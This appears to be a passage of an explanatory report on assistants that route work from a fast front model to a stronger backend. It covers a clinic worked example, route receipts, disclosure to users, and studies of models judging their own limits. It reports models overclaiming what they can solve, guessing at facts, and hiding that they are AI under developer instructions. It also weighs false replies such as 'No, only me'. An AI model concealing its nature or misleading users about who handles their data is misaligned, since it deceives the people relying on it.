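This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice depends on a few quantities. A right answer is worth *B* = 1 to the patient, a wrong one does her *L* = 2 of harm, and declining is worth 0. Handing on costs *c* = 0.3 in money and waiting (in Chow's rule, *c* was the cost of declining), and the backend succeeds with probability *q* = 0.9. The front model succeeds with probability *p*, and its own attempt costs nothing.

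| Action | Expected value | If *p* = 0.6 | If *p* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try without a backend | *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| Hand on at once | *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *c* | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At *p* = 0.6, trying is worse than saying nothing, because the four wrong answers in ten do more harm than the six right ones do good. The best choice is to hand the question on to the backend. At *p* = 0.85, trying is best, and handing the question on would be needless delegation even though the backend is slightly more accurate.

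Trying is better than declining when *p* is above two-thirds. This is Chow's rule again, with a threshold that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Handing on is better than trying when (*q* − *p*)(*B* + *L*) is greater than *c*. Here *q* − *p* is the backend's advantage in accuracy, and *B* + *L* is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one, which is 3 in this example. With these numbers, the front model should hand on whenever its chance of success is below 0.8. This is the rule from learning to defer, with a penalty for asking the backend.

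Declining is the best of the three here only if both models are too weak, with *p* below 0.67 and *q* below about 0.77. These thresholds depend heavily on how bad an error is. If a wrong answer about coverage is worth −10 to the patient instead of −2, handing on to a backend that is right nine times out of ten is worth −0.4, and trying is worth −0.65 even at *p* = 0.85, so the assistant should decline.

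The table leaves out the cascade, in which the front model tries first and escalates when it notices that it has failed. Suppose *p* = 0.6 and a late handover costs an extra 0.1 for the delay. Six times in ten the patient gets a right answer worth 1. Otherwise the front model has failed. If it notices, the handover is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and if it doesn't, the patient gets a wrong answer worth −2. If the model notices a share *d* of its failures, the cascade is worth

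0.6 + 0.4 × [0.3*d* − 2(1 − *d*)] = −0.2 + 0.92*d*.

A model that notices half its failures gets 0.26, less than the 0.4 from handing on at once. A model that notices 90% of them gets 0.63. The cascade does better than handing on at once if the model notices more than about 65% of its failures. At *p* = 0.85 the cascade does better even if the model notices none of them, so self-monitoring determines which option is better mainly for tasks of medium difficulty.

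The calculation so far assumes that the model never raises a false alarm. If it also escalates a fifth of its right answers, each false alarm replaces an answer worth 1 with a late handover worth 0.3. The model must then detect about 74% of its failures for the cascade to be worthwhile.

It also assumes that the backend does as well on the tasks the front model fails as on the others, which is unlikely, since a badly drafted clause is hard for any reader. Suppose instead that the backend succeeds on every task the front model gets right and on 75% of those it fails. Its overall success rate is still 90%, so handing on at once is still worth 0.4. But a handover after a failure is now worth −0.15, and the cascade requires the model to detect 81% of its failures. The assistant would do better to decline after a failed attempt than to escalate, which would lower the threshold to 75%.

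Bouchard's results support this worry. Escalation raises accuracy only where the first model is wrong and the next one is right, so a confidence score that picks out questions that are hard for every model leads to many escalations that don't improve the answer. Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that were equally good at separating the current model's right answers from its wrong ones. Adding a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks when the scores reflected only the current model's correctness, but the improvement disappeared when they also reflected difficulty that the models shared. A front model's low confidence on a clause therefore doesn't show whether the backend would struggle with it too.

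### Putting the stronger model in charge

In all of these designs, the weaker model judges when it needs help unless a fixed rule decides. In *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, Goedecke, who blogs about software and AI, questions whether a fast model will be "smart enough to delegate the right tasks at the right time". He adds that AI labs have found it hard to make a fast model hand tasks off well, but accepts that a model quick enough for live conversation must have some way to pass hard tasks to a slower one.

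Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a fast coding model, SWE-1.5, and let it call a stronger one when a task became tricky. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the company's account, reports that SWE-1.5 was "not good enough" to lead because it fell short in deciding when to escalate and what to ask. Sending the stronger model the full context with a broad question such as "what should I do?" helped somewhat, since the weaker model didn't have to identify the difficulty itself. The arrangement began to show benefits with SWE-1.6, an improved successor. Cognition also had more success pairing two leading models, where the handoff depended on which was better at a given subtask.

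Cognition's later system, Devin Fusion, reverses the roles. A leading model plans the work, makes the difficult decisions and reviews the results, while a cheaper model does the routine coding. Cognition reports that Devin Fusion scored 63.2 on a test of code quality at $1.43 a task, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.6 at $2.68. That is nearly the same score for 47% less money, though Cognition designed both the test and Devin Fusion.

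When a main model delegates to a cheaper one, failures are less likely to go undetected, because the cheaper model no longer has to detect them alone. According to *Devin Fusion*, a description of the system by the software vendor eesel AI, small classifiers monitor the work and can move a subtask back to the main model if it is going badly. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes Devin, told the AI Engineer panel that the supervising model by default receives only selected information, such as file names and a summary, because reading everything could cancel the savings. A supervising model that sees only a summary can still miss an error that the cheaper model left out of it.

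This design can't be used unchanged on a phone line. Coding agents can take minutes to plan, but a caller can't wait that long, so a fast front model has to talk to the caller. The backend could still follow the transcript and step in when the front model goes wrong, but this would use extra compute and send the transcript to the backend on every call, even when the front model needed no help.

In the worked example, at *p* = 0.6, a supervisor that raised the share of noticed failures from 50% to 90% would raise the cascade's value from 0.26 to 0.63. Handing on at once is already worth 0.4, so the supervision would be worthwhile only if it subtracted less than about 0.23 from the value of each request, or roughly three-quarters of what a handover subtracts.

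## Three views on what to tell the user: nothing, a notice, or a request for permission

Suppose the front model hands the physiotherapy question to the backend, then correctly tells the patient that her plan covers the treatment. She doesn't know that a second model read her policy, or that this model may belong to a company she has never dealt with. The clinic could have the assistant say nothing about the handover, mention it, or ask her permission before sending the policy.

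### The case for a quiet handover

OpenAI designed GPT-Live to hand work on without drawing attention to it. Its launch announcement describes the front model delegating "behind the scenes". OpenAI wants talking with AI to feel as fluid as working with another person, while reasoning and complex tasks happen "seamlessly in the background". Thinking Machines Lab's front model likewise presents its results at a time that suits the user.

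Such a design presumably reflects the fact that the patient asked about physiotherapy, not about software. A receptionist who looks something up doesn't name the database, and a user can treat the assistant as one assistant however many models it contains. Announcements are also more disruptive in speech than on a screen, because a caller can't skip "I'm now sending your question to a larger model" as a reader could, and the assistant may hand on several requests in one call. Mowshowitz describes a similar preference in OpenAI's revised Model Spec, which says the model should work in information from memories or earlier conversations silently or naturally where it can.

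OpenAI's launch announcement names the model that would do the background work, GPT-5.5, and doesn't argue against telling users. But users can't learn from an announcement how a particular answer was produced. OpenAI also planned to keep replacing the background model as it released new ones, so someone who read the announcement in July could not tell from it which model was in use in December. The model can also depend on the user's settings. ChatGPT's voice mode offers Instant, Medium and High reasoning, which OpenAI presents as a choice of how long the model thinks. According to a footnote about the test results, the setting also changed the model, from GPT-5.5 Instant for Instant to GPT-5.5 Thinking for Medium and High.

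The "one assistant" argument is weaker for a clinic whose backend belongs to another company. A receptionist needn't mention reading the clinic's own files, but a patient may well want to know if the receptionist faxes their policy to an outside consultant.

### The case for a notice

In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) argues that a model's name no longer identifies what produced an answer. Two requests under the same name can differ in the version of the model, the amount of computation, the use of web search and the region where processing happens. He calls this path through the system the *route*.

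The route affects how far a user should rely on an answer. A web search leaves sources that the user can check, while an answer from the model's memory does not. An answer from a fallback model may deserve less confidence than one from the model the developer chose. The clinic's patient hears the same voice whether an answer comes from the front model or the backend. If the front model tells her from general knowledge that plans like hers cover physiotherapy, she should check before she books. If the backend has read the exclusions in her own policy, she has better grounds to go ahead.

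Customers also want to know whether they got what they paid for. OpenAI sells developers a Priority service but may move some requests to the standard service if a developer's traffic rises too quickly. It then charges the standard rate and marks the change in the response, so the developer can find out. Someone who subscribes to get a stronger model has a similar interest in knowing when a weaker one answered.

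Finally, a record of the route helps people work out who is responsible for a mistake. Schmalbach invents a company called Northstar, whose product summarises contracts. One summary presents a promise to cover another party's losses as unconditional, although the contract contains an exception. The cause could be, among other things, a bad prompt, a missed clause, a fallback model that can take in less text or a corrupted file. A record of the route rules out the fallback. It also shows that the label "contract-pro-latest" pointed to the model's April version, while Northstar had tested the March one. The April version summarised exceptions more aggressively. Northstar can go back to the March version or add a test for such exceptions.

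### Route receipts

Schmalbach calls this record a *route receipt*. A shop receipt lists what a customer bought and at what price without describing the shop's supply chain, and he wants something similar for each answer from an AI system. Besides a time and some identifying numbers, every receipt would state:

- whether the model's name refers to a fixed version, a label that moves to newer versions, or a router
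- whether a fallback occurred
- whether a safety system intervened
- what kind of region handled the processing, such as one the customer selected
- whether the answer was complete
- what the receipt leaves out, and why

Providers could add the model the customer requested and the one that answered, the tools it used, the effort setting, and the chain of companies involved. They could also record whether the software cut the input short. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that the user may not know this.

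Schmalbach's receipt would omit the model's private reasoning, the router's formulas and any detail that would help someone evade the safety systems. If a provider withholds a fact, the receipt must mark the gap and give a reason, such as privacy or a trade secret. He also wants receipts to record what did not happen, such as "no fallback" or "no web search", because this helps an investigator too.

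The amount of detail depends on who is reading. The right-hand column below applies his proposal to the clinic.

| Reader | What the reader would see | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | A few short labels, such as "web search used" or "fallback used" | A line in the patient's call summary: "We checked your policy document." |
| Professional user | Visible cues about the route, because cost and quality matter to the work | The receptionist sees that the backend answered the coverage question. |
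| Developer | Structured data with each response, including the model, tools and completion status | The clinic's programmer sees that a smaller model took over at 10:14. |
| Administrator | Totals and trends | The manager sees how often requests left the agreed region. |
| Auditor | The fullest record, with the reasons for anything withheld | An inspector checks one disputed call. |

For ordinary users, Schmalbach proposes a test: "If the route materially changes the answer, surface it." Someone who wants a recipe or a joke doesn't need to see service data. The test is hard to apply because the system would have to run the request both ways to find out whether another route would have changed the answer, and that would cancel the savings from routing. The clinic would have to decide by category instead. For example, it could assume that the route matters for questions about coverage but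 not for questions about opening hours.

The test also misses cases that Schmalbach himself considers important. In one of his examples, a provider processes a correct answer outside the region a customer had agreed to, which breaks the agreement but doesn't change the answer. The patient may be in the same position, since the front model might have given her the same answer as the other company's model. Elsewhere in the paper, he uses a broader criterion: a fact about the route matters if it affects whether people can trust, reproduce, govern or challenge the answer. That criterion would cover her case.

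Schmalbach accepts that too many labels would make a product feel "anxious, bureaucratic, or broken", so he would hide the details until someone needs them. He also concedes that a company could publish a lot of data and still route requests badly, though users would then at least know which decision to challenge. Receipts would take engineering work, but much of the data already exists. He reviewed the documentation of eight platforms and serving systems in April 2026 and found parts of a receipt in each, but no complete record attached to the answer. His paper proposes receipts but doesn't test them with users, so nobody yet knows whether a label such as "fallback used" leads people to rely on answers more sensibly.

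Some failures would not show up on a receipt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe how the company unintentionally lowered the Extended thinking setting for GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and restored it on 4 February. A receipt from those weeks would probably have shown a request for extended thinking and a completed answer, because OpenAI had not meant to change anything.

Schmalbach's format has only one field for the model that answered, which is a further problem for assistants with two layers. GPT-Live paraphrases what the backend returns, so either model can introduce an error. If the backend reports that the plan covers six sessions after a doctor's referral, and the front model leaves out the referral, a receipt that names only the backend would point to the wrong model. The developer could list the backend as a tool and attach a reference to its exact result, which would show where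 the referral was left out. A phone call also has no screen for labels, so the clinic would have to send the receipt afterwards or let the caller ask about it.

### The case for asking first

A notice that arrives with the answer comes too late for a patient who objects to the handover. She can decide not to trust the answer, but another company's model has already read her insurance policy. If the policy mentions psychiatric treatment, she may want to keep that from the other company even if its model never makes a mistake.

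OpenAI accepts a version of this principle for agents. According to its release notes, in September 2025 it added a rule that an agent should act within an agreed scope, which covers its permitted actions, its subgoals and the costs. Under a companion rule, agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. Sending a document to another company is hard to reverse, so both rules seem to apply to the patient's policy.

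However, OpenAI lets the agreement be implicit. A patient who rings her clinic to ask about coverage has surely agreed to let the clinic's own systems open her policy. It is much less clear that she has agreed to let an outside company read it, unless the clinic told her beforehand. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision moved the rule on side effects from the top level of authority, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. In the October 2025 version, developers could also override rules at that level.

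Asking for permission interrupts the conversation, and people who hear the same question on every call may soon agree without listening. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure by Design* that on-screen notices can lose their effect as people get used to them. The same is probably true of spoken requests for permission.

Schmalbach suggests matching consent to the kind of work. Ordinary users wouldn't have to approve every decision about capacity, while customers in regulated fields could forbid certain routes, such as switching providers or falling back to a model they had not approved. A clinic, for example, could ask each patient once, at registration, whether an outside model may read her policy. The assistant would then ask during a call only if a request went beyond that permission.

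A request worded as "May I check with another system?" gives the patient nothing to base a decision on. The question is useful if the assistant names the company, says what it will send and offers an alternative, such as letting the front model try alone or giving her the insurer's number. Without an alternative, she has to choose between her privacy and an answer.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

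OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. A handover the user hasn't asked about is one example, and the Spec's values support different responses to it. Faithfulness to human intent favours a quiet handover when the patient only wants to know about physiotherapy. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, which favours a notice. Human agency, which Newsroom America summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, favours asking her. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revision is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

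OpenAI gives clearer guidance about admitting limits. In August 2026 it added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In the October 2025 version, it had already told the assistant to say so explicitly when it could not fulfil an instruction, do whatever remained, and refuse only if it had no way to proceed. That guidance supports moving the first caller's appointment while declining the insurance question.

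That version linked the duty to be explicit to a section on privileged information. OpenAI had clarified in September 2025 how models should treat the confidentiality of system and developer messages, which are instructions that users normally don't see. An assistant can meet both duties by saying that it can't help without revealing a confidential reason. The patient can then ring the insurer, even if she never learns why the clinic's assistant couldn't answer.

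OpenAI makes firmer promises about its own products than about its customers'. In the 2025 version of the Spec, it committed to being transparent with users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products about the important rules behind the models' behaviour. It encouraged outside developers to do the same but did not require it. These commitments are among the Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in October 2026. A patient who rings a clinic that uses GPT-Live therefore depends on what the clinic chooses to tell her.

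Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. The two companies could still want the same conduct in a case like this one.

The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and actual models can fall short of it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

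### Silence, declining to say, and falsehood

The three views differ less once the patient asks. For example, she might say, "Is anyone outside the clinic looking at this?" while another company's model is reading her policy.

| The assistant's reply | What she probably believes afterwards | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Your plan covers physiotherapy." | Whatever she believed before | Ask again |
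| "I can't discuss which systems we use." | An outside company may be involved | Stop, or ask a person at the clinic |
| "I'm the clinic's assistant." | Nobody outside is looking | Nothing, because she thinks she has her answer |
| "No, only me." | Nobody outside is looking | Nothing, for the same reason |
| "Yes, another company's model is reading it for us." | The truth | Object or carry on |

Silence may be harmless before she asks, because many callers have no view about who processes their request. It becomes misleading if the clinic has given her a reason to believe something false, for example if a recorded greeting promises that patient records never leave the clinic and the policy then goes to another company.

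Declining to say gives her less information than she wants but leaves her free to draw her own conclusions. The clinic may have a fair reason for it, such as a confidential contract with its supplier. That reason can't justify "No, only me", because declining to say protects the contract just as well. The reply "I'm the clinic's assistant" is true but misleads her almost as much, because it sounds like an answer to her question.

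In October 2025, when OpenAI changed which model handled sensitive conversations, it publicly committed that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked. This policy allows ChatGPT to say nothing until the user asks, and then requires a true answer.

Gausen and Wallbridge, of the UK's AI Security Institute, and their colleagues tested how models respond when asked whether the user is talking to an AI, but not when asked which model had answered. They ran 7,000 test cases in text and 42,000 in voice, with three kinds of instructions. Some told the model only that it was a helpful assistant, some gave it a role, such as a woman called Jane, and some ordered it never to say that it was an AI. They counted only a clear statement, such as "Yes, I'm an AI assistant", as disclosure.

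With the plain instructions, models often disclosed that they were AI. The rate dropped substantially when they played a role and fell almost to zero under some instructions to conceal it. It also varied between companies and between text and voice. A low rate doesn't show how often models lied, because evasive replies also count as failures to disclose. Still, if a developer's instruction can stop a model from admitting that it is an AI, a similar instruction could probably stop it from admitting that another company's model did the work.

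Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model, through training or an attached classifier, because a business that deploys the model can easily remove an on-screen label. This works for a fact that never changes, such as that the model is an AI. But a backend can change from one week to the next, and under client delegation the front model may have no information about where the clinic's software sent the request. If the patient asks which company's model read her policy, the front model may guess wrong and give her a false answer, even though nobody meant to deceive her. To prevent this, the clinic's software could silently supply the backend's name with the result, and the clinic could instruct the model to say "I don't know" when the name is missing.

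The study also distinguishes being an AI from playing a role. A model may answer to "Jane" or act as a maths tutor, as long as it tells the truth when asked whether it is human. The clinic could likewise give its whole system, including the backend, one name and one voice, as long as the assistant either answers truthfully when a patient asks who is reading her policy or says openly that it can't tell her.

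## Can a model tell that a task is beyond it?

A front model can decline a task or hand it on at the right moment only if something signals that the task is too hard for it. In the worked example above, trying first was better than handing on at once only if the model detected about two-thirds of its own failures. Researchers have tested four main ways of getting such a signal, which the table applies to the clinic.

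| Method | What happens at the clinic | When the signal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | The front model says whether it can work out if the plan covers physiotherapy. | Before it tries |
| Train it to predict its own success | The front model makes the same choice, after practising on questions with known results. | Before it tries |
| Check whether its answers agree | The front model reads the policy several times and software compares the answers. | After several tries |
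| Compare its tool choices | Software measures how strongly the front model prefers "reschedule" to "cancel". | After it proposes an action, before it acts |

### Asking the model

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave 490 maths questions to models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. For each question, the model chose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. In a separate run, each model attempted all 490. Every model chose to solve more questions than it got right in the separate run, and some chose to solve nearly all 490.

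The bias was just as strong in programming. Two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), delegated at most two of 722 Python problems, although they solved only 8% and 17% of the hardest group. A clinic that relied on a model like these to hand over tasks it couldn't do would almost never get a handover. Yang and colleagues tried only one prompt, and different wording might produce better results.

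### Training a model to predict its own success

The same researchers then trained four Qwen3 models and two OLMo2 models to choose better. To find out what each model could do, they first had it answer every training question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right. The science questions needed three right answers because they were multiple choice, which makes a lucky guess more likely.

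The training used reinforcement learning. The model read a question, wrote a short analysis and chose whether to solve or delegate. It received +1 if the choice matched the record of what it could do and −1 if it didn't. It made each choice 16 times, and training made the attempts that scored above the average of the 16 more likely.

At first this gave most of the Qwen3 models almost nothing to learn from, because they chose to solve nearly every question and all 16 attempts usually got the same score. The researchers therefore started with a warm-up on questions where the attempts differed. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test questions.

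Training a model to imitate the correct choices is simpler, but models that learned to output only the correct choice kept, on average, 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. The training had damaged the ability the model was supposed to assess, so the choices it had memorised were right for the more capable model it had been before training. The models trained by reward kept all of their original performance on average.

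Yang and colleagues scored the choices with *macro F1*. For each of the two choices, F1 combines how often the model was right when it made that choice with how often it made that choice when it should have. Macro F1 averages the two F1 scores, so a model can't do well by always choosing the same thing. On the maths test, Qwen3-4B would score 0.43 by always choosing to solve. Training raised the model's score from 0.51 to 0.80 in maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science.

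A model could get such scores by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without learning anything about itself. To check, the researchers had an unrelated model, OLMoE, attempt the 722 programming problems 32 times each. The trained Qwen models' choices about which problems to delegate followed their own success rates more closely than OLMoE's. These choices also beat a rule that delegated the same number of problems, starting with those OLMoE failed most often.

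These Qwen models had trained only on maths or science, so the skill carried over to programming. But Qwen3-4B trained on maths scored only 0.51 on science, about the same as chance. A clinic would have to test its front model on insurance questions before trusting its judgment about them.

### The routing test

In the practical test, the small models were the front models and Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, was the backend. The table shows the share of the 490 maths questions that each arrangement got right.

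| Arrangement | Qwen3-1.7B in front | Qwen3-4B in front |
|---|---|---|
| Front model alone | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Untrained front model chooses | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Random choice, with as many handovers as the trained model made | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Trained front model chooses | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Backend alone | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Handing any questions to a much better model raises accuracy, so the comparison with random choice matters most. Selecting which questions to hand on added about 8.2 percentage points over random choice for both front models. The smaller model handed on 96 questions, a fifth of the total, and closed half the accuracy gap between itself and the backend. The larger model handed on 73 and closed nearly two-thirds of its own gap.

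Each choice took 0.53 seconds with the smaller model and 0.39 seconds with the larger one, which wrote a shorter analysis. That is fast enough for a phone call, but the researchers timed it on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, and the same model would be slower on a patient's phone. Putting the choice before the analysis could save time. In the three settings Yang and colleagues tested, this order lowered macro F1 by at most 4.7 percentage points.

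Their definition of "solvable" is generous for this purpose. A model that gets a maths question right one time in five has about a two-in-three chance of getting it right at least once in five attempts. If it does, it learns to keep that question, even though a caller would get only one answer, which would usually be wrong.

A second experiment measured how often the backend can help. Qwen3-1.7B failed on 49.1% of science questions. The backend, Qwen3-32B, could correctly answer about three in five of those (29.9% of all questions), fewer than the three in four that the worked example assumed. Both models failed on 19.2% of questions, so handing those on would only have added cost.

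The researchers therefore changed the reward. The front model now earned its own estimated chance of success if it kept a question, and the backend's chance minus a fixed penalty for the call if it handed the question on. This reward turns the rule from learning to defer into a training signal. Models trained this way chose better than they did with any other usable method in the test, though with high penalties they stopped handing questions on altogether. The experiment did not let the front model decline, although declining would have been the best response to many of the questions that both models failed.

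### Checking whether answers agree

*Routing Without Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CARGO, a system that requires no training. It gives the front model the same question several times under differently worded instructions, then calculates the share of answers that match the most common one. If the model concludes in four out of five attempts that the policy covers physiotherapy, the agreement is 0.8.

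The usual way to get varied answers is to add randomness to the model's choice of words. Chen and colleagues found that a little randomness left the answers too similar to be informative, while a lot made them less reliable. Rewording the instructions produced useful variation without this loss of reliability.

Every extra reading takes time, so CARGO stops once its estimate of the agreement is precise enough. For example, with no prior expectation, if eight out of eight answers match, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is between about 0.66 and 1. If four out of eight match, the range is about 0.21 to 0.79, so CARGO would need more readings to reach the same precision.

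The developer decides what share of questions should go to the backend. CARGO uses a sample batch to adjust the level of agreement it requires until it sends roughly that share. This makes costs predictable, but the developer has to choose the share well. If a clinic sets it at 30%, CARGO will send about 30% of questions to the backend whether the front model would have failed on 10% of all the clinic's questions or on 50%.

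Chen and colleagues tested three small models on six sets of questions, with 30% of questions handed on to DeepSeek-R1. CARGO had the best accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations, tied for first in one and came a close second in the other. On a set of competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B with CARGO got 87.3% right, compared with 80.6% when the model rated its own confidence and 74.1% with random handovers.

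A separately trained router got 80.8% on those problems, which resembled its training material. On a different maths test it got 49.6%, worse than random routing at 55.7%, while CARGO got 65.8%. Part of CARGO's lead may come from voting rather than routing, because when it keeps a question it gives the most common of several answers, which is often more accurate than a single attempt.

Yang and colleagues also tested agreement, in a version that adds randomness instead of rewording the instructions. The table gives macro F1 for Qwen3-4B.

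| Signal | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the least likely word fragment in one answer | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Trained prediction, before answering | 0.80 | 0.64 |

On science questions, agreement among repeated attempts was clearly better than the trained prediction, and it was also better with OLMo2-7B. The scoring may have favoured agreement, since a science question counted as solvable only if the model got it right at least three times in five, which requires consistency. But training doesn't seem to capture everything that repeated attempts reveal.

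Checking for agreement keeps callers waiting on a phone line, because the front model has to answer the question several times before the system can decide to hand it on. The callers with the hardest questions wait longest. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If it always overlooks the definition that excludes physiotherapy, all five readings will agree on the wrong answer.

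### Deciding again at every step

An agent that books appointments has to choose tools as well as answer questions. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes STEPGATE, a system that decides before each action whether the front model should carry it out.

One signal is the *tool-choice margin*, the gap in probability between the front model's first and second choice of tool. If a patient says "Take me off Tuesday" and the model gives the cancellation tool 90% and the rescheduling tool 5%, the choice is clear. If the figures are 48% and 45%, the model may be about to cancel an appointment that the patient wanted to move. A wide margin shows only that one tool fits better than the others on the list, so it gives little protection when the right tool is missing.

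STEPGATE combines the margin with other signals, including the model's uncertainty over individual words, whether the tool call has the required format, errors earlier in the task, and how much harm the action could do. A small program turns these signals into an estimated chance of failure. The front model acts if the estimate is low, and the backend takes the step if it is high. If the estimate is in between, the front model proposes the action several more times, the software checks whether the proposals agree, and the model may revise its proposal once.

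Combining the signals seems to matter. In a test of single actions, Younesi's program gave a failing action a higher estimate than a successful one 83% of the time. With uncertainty over words as the only signal, the figure was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Younesi doesn't report how much the tool-choice margin contributed by itself.

In the main test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a backend with 7 billion worked through 100 scripted tasks involving calendars, email, files and search. The tasks averaged about four steps.

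| Arrangement | Actions the backend took | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Front model alone | 0% | 48% |
| One decision at the start of each task | 30% | 57% |
| Random decision at each step | 30% | 60% |
| Agreement among five proposals at each step | 38% | 66% |
| STEPGATE | 30% | 69% |
| Backend alone | 100% | 82% |

STEPGATE's lead over one decision per task is statistically clear, but its lead over random decisions at each step is not. All the models came from one family, Qwen2.5, which is now old.

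Even so, the result is a problem for the view that a front model should hand a task on at once. Only the arrangement with a single decision at the start could hand on a whole task that way, and it completed 57% of tasks. Sending a random 30% of whole tasks to the backend would have completed about 58%. Apparently, the router could barely predict from the starting request which tasks would go wrong.

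In Younesi's example, a user asks the agent to find a meeting and move it if the room is unavailable. The search is easy. The task becomes difficult only if the search returns several meetings that might be the right one, and risky only when the agent changes the calendar. By contrast, the difficulty of a maths question is all in its text, which may be why the models in Yang and colleagues' test could judge it in advance.

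Deciding at every step whether to hand a task on also causes problems. By the time the front model hands it on, it may already have cancelled the Tuesday appointment. Yuan and colleagues point out that switching models also takes more computation as a conversation grows, because the new model has to process everything said so far. A router that considers only the current turn will therefore tend to stay with the model it is already using, even when the other would suit later turns better. A clinic's call that began with simple questions could stay with the front model after becoming too difficult for it.

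A clinic could limit the damage by letting the front model look things up freely but, when in doubt, handing the task on before the first action that changes anything. STEPGATE is similar in that it requires more confidence for risky actions. Younesi's test is too small to show whether this requirement helps. At the same number of handovers, removing the information about risk left the completion rate unchanged and led to one more wrong risky action in 52 tasks.

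### How much work stays on the device

*OpenPhone* (Jiang and Huang, 2025) describes an agent that operates Android apps. A model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, starts each task, and a cloud model can take over. Before the task begins, the system estimates its difficulty and sets the step at which monitoring will start. The delay is meant to avoid paying for the cloud model too early. Once monitoring starts, the system looks for repeated actions, departures from the expected path and poor choices. If it finds any, the cloud model finishes the task.

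The cloud model still took about 65% of the steps, but the number of cloud calls fell by only about 10% because sharing the work made the tasks longer. If the cloud model alone would need 10 steps, a 10% saving leaves it with 9. If those 9 are 65% of the total, the whole task now takes about 14 steps, so the phone's model and the monitoring add about five steps and save the cloud model one.

Sharing the work also lowered accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone completed 56.5% of the benchmark's 138 tasks, the phone's model alone completed 15.2%, and the two together completed 47.1%. If the 10% reduction in cloud calls holds for that pair, the agent made about 8% more cloud calls per completed task than Gemini would have made alone. Jiang and Huang found no such drop in accuracy on a separate set of tasks in four common apps, including Chrome and Gmail.

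OpenPhone's small model was much weaker at its tasks than the front models in Yang and colleagues' test were at maths, and small models have improved since 2025. When the front model can do little, even a perfect router has to send most of the work to the cloud. Routing also matters little when the front model is nearly as good as the backend. In Younesi's test of single actions, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 88.5% of the time alone and the backend 92.3%. Sending about half of the steps to the backend raised success to 90.4% when a trained router chose them and 90.8% when they were chosen at random. Self-assessment is most useful when the front model can do a good share of the work and the backend can do much of the rest.

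### What guessing at facts shows

Most of these experiments used small open models. For the leading models, there are regular figures on a related question, whether a model declines to answer a factual question when it would otherwise get it wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience to measure this. Its overall score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59%, it answered about 24 wrongly and left about 16 unanswered.

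The rates for current models differ widely. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low rate shows that a model is cautious, but not that it knows its limits. A model that declined every question would score 0%, even if it could have answered half of them. Macro F1 avoids this problem by lowering the score of a model that hands on work it could have done. In early September, the small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's results page, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43. If that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, as its description suggests, Fable 5.1 guessed at about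 seven in ten of the questions it didn't get right. In the April results, too, one model was the most accurate, GPT-5.5, and another had the lowest rate, Grok 4.20.

Most of what a clinic's assistant has to do is also unlike recalling a fact. A model may have some sign that it never learned a date, but when it misreads an insurance policy there is no such gap to detect. The ability to judge maths questions didn't always carry over to science, so there is little reason to assume that caution about facts carries over to reading policies or using tools.

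The figures are more useful as a warning about backends, because the models at the top of these rankings are more likely to do the work behind an assistant than to run on a phone. Even if a front model recognises its limits perfectly and hands the patient's question on at once, the patient still gets a guess if the backend produces one when it lacks the answer.

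## Do assistants stop when the tool they need is missing?

An assistant can tell that a tool is missing by reading its list of tools, and by spring 2026 the best models usually noticed. They did much worse when a fact was missing, and they often didn't ask for help even when they noticed a gap.

To study this, testers start with a task that the assistant can do, change one thing, and record what the assistant does next.

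| What the tester does | At the clinic | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tool | The calendar tool disappears from the assistant's list. | Whether the assistant stops or invents a result |
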